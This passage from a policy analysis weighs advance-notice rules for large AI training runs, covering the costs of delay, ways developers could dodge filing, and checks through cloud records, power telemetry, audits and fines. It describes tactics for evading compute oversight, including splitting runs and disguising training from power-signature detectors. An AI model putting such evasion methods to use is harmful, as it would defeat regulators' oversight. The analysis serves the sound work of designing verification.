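Alder would usually have other work for the chips, such as running experiments or serving customers. It could also try to sublet the cluster. Brokers say some AI startups are already looking to offload capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. But a company subletting into an oversupplied market will collect less rent than it pays, and few tenants want 100,000 chips for 13 days.

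A delay could also cost more than the rent. Alder has the cluster until 30 September and expects to finish around 7 September. A 13-day delay would use more than half of the time it set aside for restarts. A 30-day delay would push the end of training to 7 October, a week after the lease ends and in the middle of the biosecurity group's two weeks of testing.

Alder would also lose sales during the delay. If the new model would have earned it an extra $6.6 million a day in profit, or $2.4 billion a year, each day's delay would cost as much in lost sales as in idle chips. A very successful model could earn more. Some customers would buy a month later, but others would sign with a rival and stay there. Cheaper chips wouldn't necessarily reduce this loss. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents and the prices customers pay for AI output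 moved in opposite directions in 2026.

For the largest companies, $197 million is still a manageable sum. Anthropic recently spent more than that on computing and infrastructure every two days.

A slow office could make the delay much longer. OpenAI's proposed law would have the government evaluate models before release, but let a company go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan objects that such a rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", and suggests a limited extension instead. The same choice comes up before training. If the wait ends automatically, an overworked office will let runs start without review, but Alder can't plan if the wait lasts until the office has finished. A single fixed-length extension seems the best compromise, but officials should rarely need it, because one idle day on Alder's cluster costs as much as employing nearly 19 reviewers for a year.

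### Changing the plan

Filing on 1 April avoids idle time, but it makes Alder commit to a plan two months before training. Alder will still be running small experiments in April and May, and will find ways to improve the plan from some of them. The earlier it has to file, the more likely it is to want a change afterwards.

Most changes would cause little delay under the amendment rule proposed earlier. If Alder decided in July to add hacking tasks to its reinforcement learning, it could take comments while pre-training continued, since those tasks wouldn't begin until August.

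Waiting is expensive when a run can't continue as planned and can't change without permission. Suppose this happens in one run out of ten and the comment period on an amendment is ten days. On average, that adds one idle day per run, or $6.6 million. A full 30-day period would add three days, or almost $20 million. Waiting for comments on a harmless repair, such as Marin's change of architecture, would waste money, so Alder should be able to make such repairs at once.

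It is harder to estimate how often a company would stick with a worse plan to avoid the paperwork of changing it. The loss wouldn't appear in any accounts, and sometimes the better plan would also have been the safer one. The amendment rule removes the most harmful version of this problem by letting companies make safety improvements immediately.

### Three designs

The table compares three options: a confidential notice with a 14-day wait, a public summary with 30 days of comment, and a full impact statement. It assumes that the impact statement takes 20,000 hours of Alder's time and three working years of officials' time. It also assumes that the statement takes 2.2 years to complete, the median for American environmental impact statements.

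| Cost | Confidential notice, 14 days | Public summary, 30 days of comment | Full impact statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the filing | $67,000 | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Reviewing it | $16,000 | $160,000 | $1 million |
| Reviewers for 30 filings a year | 1 or 2 | 14 to 20 | 90 |
| Delay if Alder files on 1 April | None | None | About two years |
| Delay if Alder files on 1 June and the chips sit idle | $92 million | $197 million | Alder would give up the cluster |
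| Changes of plan, average per run | Almost nothing, if amendments need no wait | $6.6 million, with a ten-day wait | Possibly months for a revised statement |
| Models Google would release during the wait, at its autumn pace | 1 | 2 or 3 | About 65 |

A full statement for every run is not feasible. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, so at that pace it would release about five more versions while officials finished the statement on one. A broad statement covering all large runs, with a short assessment of each new one, would be about as burdensome as the public summary.

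The choice between the public and confidential versions is closer. If Alder files on time, the public version costs about $7 million a run, and its benefit is about $10 million when each fault does $1 billion of harm. The confidential version costs less than $100,000. If officials working alone were half as likely to recognise a fault as they would be with public comment, its benefit would be about $5 million, and its net benefit would be larger than the public version's. The public version has the larger net benefit once the harm from each fault exceeds about $1.4 billion.

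But nearly all of the $7 million comes from the ten-day wait for amendments. If Alder could make harmless repairs without waiting, the public version would cost about $600,000 and would be worth choosing if the harm were above about $100 million. These thresholds are imprecise because they rest on guesses about probabilities. The calculation does suggest that lawmakers should worry less about the length of the form than about anything that could stop a cluster. If the harm were $1 billion, one idle day would cost two-thirds of the benefit. If it were $100 billion, the benefit would be about $1 billion a run, enough to justify even 30 idle days.

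### A three-month lead

Critics of rules like these worry that companies elsewhere will keep training models. European leaders share this worry and haven't decided whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because doing so could hurt them economically and geopolitically if other countries don't follow, according to New York Times reporting cited in Uuk. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. That trust might help a company's sales, but the company would still lose the month it spent waiting.

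A 30-day delay would use up about a third of the lead that the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, have over the best models anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by Epoch AI, puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months, so the same delay would use up about a seventh of that lead.

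Repeated delays would be worse. Suppose an American company trains one model after another, each taking four months, and a new rule adds 30 idle days before every run. The company would then advance at 80% of its former speed and lose about 73 days a year to a Chinese rival that didn't have to wait, which is most of the three-month lead.

That is the strongest case against a waiting period, but it depends on the wait falling between runs. If Alder files its next plan while the current model is still in post-training, it loses no time. The calculation also assumes that the company learns nothing during the idle month, although its researchers would still have experiments to run. The measured gap compares only published models, and the leading labs have stronger ones they haven't released, so the real lead may be longer.

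The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes would be harder to fit into a company's schedule. It begins when a much stronger model is finished, so it can't overlap with planning.

Domestic rivals are less of a problem, because the same rule would apply to all of them. A company that filed late could still fall behind. At Google's recent pace, a single competitor might release two or three new models during a 30-day wait.

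### A tollbooth for newcomers

Rules can also protect big companies from small ones. OpenAI promises that its proposal would reduce risk without locking today's industry structure into law, but Khan calls this safeguard "asserted rather than engineered". Khan describes audits and evaluations as a tollbooth at the point where a startup tries to become a frontier developer, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

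Supporters reply that very few companies would reach the threshold. The Commerce Department described the few it expected its rule to cover as "well-resourced technology companies", and planned to update the threshold as technology advanced. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million at $2.74 per chip-hour, so supporters argue that a $400,000 filing would not deter a company that can afford one.

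The supporters are right about paperwork, but a wait would be harder on newcomers, who are less able to find other work for their chips. Suppose a startup rents 40,000 chips for its first run of this size, which would take 72 days. Thirty idle days would cost $79 million and raise its computing bill by 41%. Alder could give its chips to customers or other research teams, but the startup may have no customers and only one project. The startup is also less likely to know the procedure and so more likely to file late.

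Exempting newcomers would be a mistake, since officials know least about a company that has never trained a large model. A better remedy would be to start the 30-day wait when a company files a complete draft, even if it hasn't yet raised the money or signed a contract for the chips. A startup could then wait while salaries were its only expense.

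## How developers could game the system and how to check them

A company that files late could lose $197 million from idle chips, and one that files a candid notice may have to defend its choices in public. Some companies will therefore try to avoid filing, or will file notices with very little information. Most of these tactics resemble ordinary engineering decisions, so a rule that punished every departure from a plan would also punish honest companies.

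### Splitting one run into four

Alder's run takes 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Alder could save the model after each quarter of the work and call the next quarter a new run. Each run would then take 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. The split would cost almost nothing and produce the same model, but without public notice the virologist would never learn about the genomes. Highway departments split projects in much the same way when they assess a road one section at a time.

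Anyone with access to Alder's records could easily connect the parts, because each would start from the parameters the previous one produced, on the same rented chips, with no gap.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both respond by adding the parts together. The definitions of SB 53 in Counsel Stack, a legal database, count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, uses almost the same words. Alder's total would grow like this:

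| Part | FLOP in this part | Total for the model | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 2 | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 3 | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.55 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 4 | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The total would pass 10²⁶ on 29 June, four weeks into training, which is too late for advance notice. SB 53 avoids this problem because it also counts computing power that the developer *intends* to use. The notice trigger suggested earlier needs similar wording, because part 1 alone would not take the model over the threshold. All the runs in one plan should count as one run. Alder might deny having such a plan, but a four-month chip rental would be good evidence of one.

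Developers might still stay under a computing threshold by splitting up training. SB 53 combines the revenue of companies under common control but not their computing power, so four sister companies could each train one part of a model. A judge might reject that arrangement, but legislators could remove the doubt by adding "together with its affiliates". A developer could also train several models separately and merge them, as the K2 Team did with its five specialist models. The FRONTIER Act mentions merging in its emergency powers but not in its definition of a frontier model.

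Distillation, which means training a new model on an old model's answers, is the biggest gap. The new model isn't a modification of the old one, so its compute count starts at zero. Training the student model described earlier would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Alder's large model uses about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so generating the student's 20 trillion tokens of training text would take another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if both counted, the total would be only about half the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover models trained largely on another model's outputs, but only once the Secretary has issued an order against the first model.

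Requiring a full notice for every distilled model would overwhelm the office, since companies make many small ones. A one-line entry naming the teacher model would be enough for most. If the teacher had reached a risk threshold, the distilled model should still need a full notice.

Developers may also no longer need to split training runs to stay below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a company could match Alder's model about 13 months later with a single run below 10²⁶ FLOP. The July FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, whereas a notice rule should let them do both.

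### Calling a new model an update

Suppose Alder finishes its model in September and gives it another large round of reinforcement learning in November. If Alder calls the result an update, it might avoid a second notice and waiting period. Alder could sincerely believe it is an update, since OpenAI reportedly built several generations of models on one base. The amount of extra training would show in chip bills and logs, and outsiders might see a sudden jump in test scores.

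Under SB 53, a developer has some say over what counts as a new model. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains that the developer's own framework defines which modifications to a model are large enough to require a new public report. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by having officials write the criteria, but it defines a substantial modification by changes in how a company deploys the model, such as a new feature, so more training might not qualify.

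The trigger suggested earlier requires a notice when further training, whatever the developer calls it, adds more than a quarter to the total compute. For Alder, a quarter is 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 85% of its reinforcement-learning budget, so it could still make a very large change without triggering a notice. The amendment rules should therefore keep applying after the run ends. Alder would then have to file before adding hacking tasks in November, however small the update.

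### Filing a notice that tells readers little

Each January, Alder could file a standing notice for "one or more general-purpose models of up to 10²⁸ FLOP, using text, code and scientific data". It would never have to wait again, and could claim that any later change had been part of the plan. Readers would see that the notice had no start date and covered several models under one filing number. The rule should require a separate number for each run, limit how wide the estimates can be, and cancel a notice if training hasn't started within six months. Companies could still file shared material, such as a description of their security, once and refer back to it.

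A vague notice is harder to deal with. Alder might promise "diverse data sources and appropriate testing", partly because its lawyers prefer promises that nobody can prove it broke. The FRONTIER Act forbids knowingly inaccurate statements in model reports, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that testing was not "appropriate". Officials could spot boilerplate by comparing each notice with the company's last one.

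The best remedy is a form that requires numbers and dates, with a waiting period that starts only when the office accepts the form as complete. The office would need its own deadline, perhaps five working days, or it could delay a run indefinitely by asking for more information. Blanket confidentiality claims can make a notice just as uninformative, so Alder should have to justify each one.

Alder could also file 600 pages, with the genomes in a table on page 431, and point to that page if anyone complained later. A language model can search the filing in minutes, but the search works best when somebody already suspects what to look for. Alder should have to put hazardous data at the top of a two-page summary, and officials should treat a hazard that appears only in an annex as undisclosed. Fake comments could hide the virologist's objection in a similar way, and the expert panel's short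 list of significant comments would help officials find it.

### Filing late, switching plans and moving away

Alder could start training on 1 June, file on 20 June and blame an administrative oversight. It would save the cost of the wait, and by the time officials complained it would have spent over $100 million on the run. Larch Compute's records would show the dates. If Larch also checked for a filing number, as suggested earlier, Alder would be unlikely to file late by accident. Alder should also have to pause training for as long as the wait it skipped.

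A company could also file on time and then change the plan. Alder could leave the genomes out of its April notice and add them in July, after the comment period had closed. This resembles outcome switching in clinical trials. The change would show in the data records if Alder couldn't rewrite them.

A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file, would help with that. On 1 April Alder would give the authority a hash of its list of training data. The authority could learn almost nothing about the list from the hash, but Alder couldn't change the list later without changing the hash. An auditor could therefore confirm in October that Alder was showing the original list. The auditor would still need the training logs to find out whether Alder had trained on the listed data.

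Moving the run is more expensive. Alder could rent a cluster through a subsidiary in a country with no notice law, or pay another company to train the model and then license it. A longer wait at home would make this more attractive. But a cluster of this size would be difficult to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put the 2025 cost of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. They would combine chip-sales records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers to find such clusters.

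The duty to file should fall on any company that orders, controls or plans to use the model, wherever the chips are. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind a developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps the developer break an order, and a notice law could borrow that wording. Reaching a foreign company that never did business in the United States would require an international agreement.

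### What each kind of evidence can prove

A **cloud provider** knows who rented its chips, how many and for how long. It can use this to estimate the maximum size of a run, but not to learn what data or rewards the run used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says a provider can fairly easily spot a run spread across its own data centres, but a customer who uses several providers is harder to catch. If Alder rented 25,000 chips from each of four companies, each would see only 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers should report large customers well below the notice threshold, perhaps at 10²⁵ FLOP, so that one office can add up the totals.

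Splitting a run this way is getting easier. Chips in different places have to exchange results, but in INTELLECT-1, a run over the internet, they did so only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and warns that frontier runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade. Alder's model uses 100 times as many parameters at once, so Alder probably couldn't train its model this way yet.

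**Chip and power records** can show that training is happening. A cloud customer controls only its own software, so the provider can read the chips' activity counters independently. A developer that owns its chips could tamper with the readings, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) concludes that these chips would need built-in protection.

Power readings taken outside the building are harder to fake. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so a site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated sites whose operators claimed to be running only finished models. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm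 rate of 1%. It needed at least two power readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising training. The only one that worked, varying the amount of work in each step enormously, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same loss. If that held for Alder's $650 million run, hiding it would cost an extra $600 million to $1.7 billion, several times the cost of waiting 30 days.

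These results come from simulations, and real sites may be messier. The method is most useful where a company says it isn't training. If Alder openly runs experiments at a site every day, the meter won't show which experiments needed a notice.

Auditors who can read the training logs can prove the most. They can check the data, the rewards, the dates and whether the monitors were running. They can also test the logs by repeating a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the model, using the recorded data, and checking whether the result is close to the next saved copy. Repeating a thousandth of Alder's run would cost about $650,000.

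The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to records, staff and systems, though a company could require them to read sensitive material on site. The Act would also forbid tying an auditor's pay to the findings. But the audit is annual and covers the company's general framework, so Alder's run could end months before anyone looked at the logs. Under a notice system, auditors should check at least one run while it is still going.

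**Whistleblowers** can prove intent, which machines can't record. An employee might have the message in which a manager suggested calling a new model an update. But speaking up can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

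Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and other AI staff weren't illegal. A notice law would partly fix this, because failing to report a run would be an offence. SB 53 has its own protections, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for them.

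The July FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a serious safety incident, so ARI slightly overstated the problem when it complained that the act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. But a missing notice wouldn't count as a serious safety incident, and *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees who made such reports would have no protection against losing their jobs.

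**The later model report** is the only check that needs no special access. Anyone could compare Alder's April notice with its October report and ask about the differences. The comparison could reveal a contradiction, but not a false statement that Alder repeated in both. It would often fail under the FRONTIER Act because the report doesn't have to give the model's training data, computing power or training dates. The report should repeat every line of the notice, with what Alder planned beside what it did. A company would need to send the authority a similar report on any model it keeps for its own use.

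### How much California can verify

California's experience suggests that checking is harder to set up than disclosure. In Carnegie's study of SB 53, Ziosi and others call the law's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. Ziosi and others say California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They treat the amount of detail in a framework as an open question, and that detail determines how much there is to verify.

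ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) said the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the state to rely on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed two laws on auditing, but they leave much of the problem unsolved. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) says that one creates government-approved auditors whom companies don't have to use, and the other starts a register of auditors in 2029.

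Outsiders can confirm that a company has published a framework and that its model reports appear to follow it, but it is much harder for them to confirm that the company ran the monitors it described. METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring only after seeing unpublished examples. A report for Governor Newsom has proposed independent monitors inside the labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Such monitors could check a training notice against the run itself.

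### How large a fine would have to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

fine × chance of paying it > gain from breaking the rule

The chance of paying combines the chance that officials discover the violation with the chance that they then collect the fine. The FRONTIER Act has no notice requirement, but its fine for breaking its transparency rules is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. Here is how that would apply to Alder:

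| What Alder does | Gain | Largest fine | Chance of paying needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on 1 June and starts training at once, skipping the 30-day wait | $197 million | $30 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Starts on 1 June without filing; officials find out on 30 September | $197 million | $122 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Starts on 1 June without filing; officials find out a year later | $197 million | $365 million | 54% |
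| Could have filed on 1 April with no delay, but never files; officials find out a year after training starts | $400,000 | $365 million | 0.1% |

The first two rows show that a daily fine of $1 million is too small when the chips cost $6.6 million a day. Prosecutors might count several violations at once, but they would need at least seven a day to match the gain in the first row. The bill's $10,000 daily fine for operating without a company registration would be trivial. Its fine for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million a day, so it could reach $300 million over 30 days. That maximum would deter Alder if it thought it had at least a 66% chance of paying.

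The last row is more encouraging. A company that plans ahead saves only the cost of the paperwork by not filing, so even a small chance of a fine should be enough to make it file. Making early filing easy may therefore improve compliance more than raising the fine would. But the table leaves out the value of secrecy. If Alder mainly wants to keep critics from learning about the genomes, it could gain much more than $400,000 by not filing.

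Developers may also be unlikely to pay a fine. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill sets up the office responsible for most of this work in a single line of its definitions. The FDA could have imposed billions of dollars in fines for missing trial results but apparently imposed none. If Alder thinks it has a 30% chance of paying, the fine has to exceed $657 million to deter it, roughly the cost of the whole run. A maximum fine equal to the run's computing cost would be about right and would adjust automatically for smaller companies.

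Bad publicity might deter a large company more than a fine would. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. A fine of $365 million is about 0.03% of that, while a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $13 billion. But Anthropic reached that valuation after disclosing several safety failures, so investors may not care much about a missed filing.

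A compulsory pause would be harder to dismiss as a business expense. If officials caught Alder during training, they could make it pause for twice as long as the wait it skipped. A 60-day pause would cost Alder $394 million, enough to deter it even without a fine if it expected at least a 50% chance of getting caught. If officials found out after the run, they could delay the model's release or internal use instead.

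### Honest changes of plan

Suppose Alder's finished model took 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the 4.25 × 10²⁶ at which the company has to amend its notice. Perhaps training became unstable in July, Alder repeated part of it, and the company filed an amendment as soon as its engineers saw that the total would pass the threshold. Or perhaps a budget from March already contained the larger number, and somebody put a smaller one in the notice to mislead rivals. The final figure is the same in both cases, so officials need dated records to tell them apart.

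The log of deviations suggested earlier would supply most of the evidence, but officials would also need to see what the company knew when it filed its notice. A change that made the run riskier deserves more suspicion than one that fixed a fault, especially if the company didn't report it until someone asked. A single late amendment proves little, but a company whose runs always turn out larger than its notices stated is probably understating them on purpose.

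The FRONTIER Act makes a similar distinction. It bans false statements in model reports only when a company makes them knowingly, and it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also gives a large developer 30 days to publish its reasons after a significant change to its safety framework. Thirty days would be too long for a training notice, since it is about a quarter of the time Alder has its cluster.

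A notice law could protect honest companies by separating forecasts from commitments. Alder would have to explain a wrong forecast, but would not be fined unless it had known the forecast was wrong. If the law fined companies for every wrong forecast, they would make vague promises and give ranges too wide to be useful. Breaking a commitment, such as the ban on network access, would be more serious, but Alder should still avoid a fine if the breach was accidental, it had taken reasonable precautions, and it fixed and reported the problem within four business days of discovering it.

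The scoring error that Anthropic disclosed in April is a good test of this rule. Under a notice law, the company should have to correct the entry and explain how the error happened, without paying a fine. If the same error appeared in the next run, officials could reasonably ask whether the company had taken enough care, and fine it if it hadn't.
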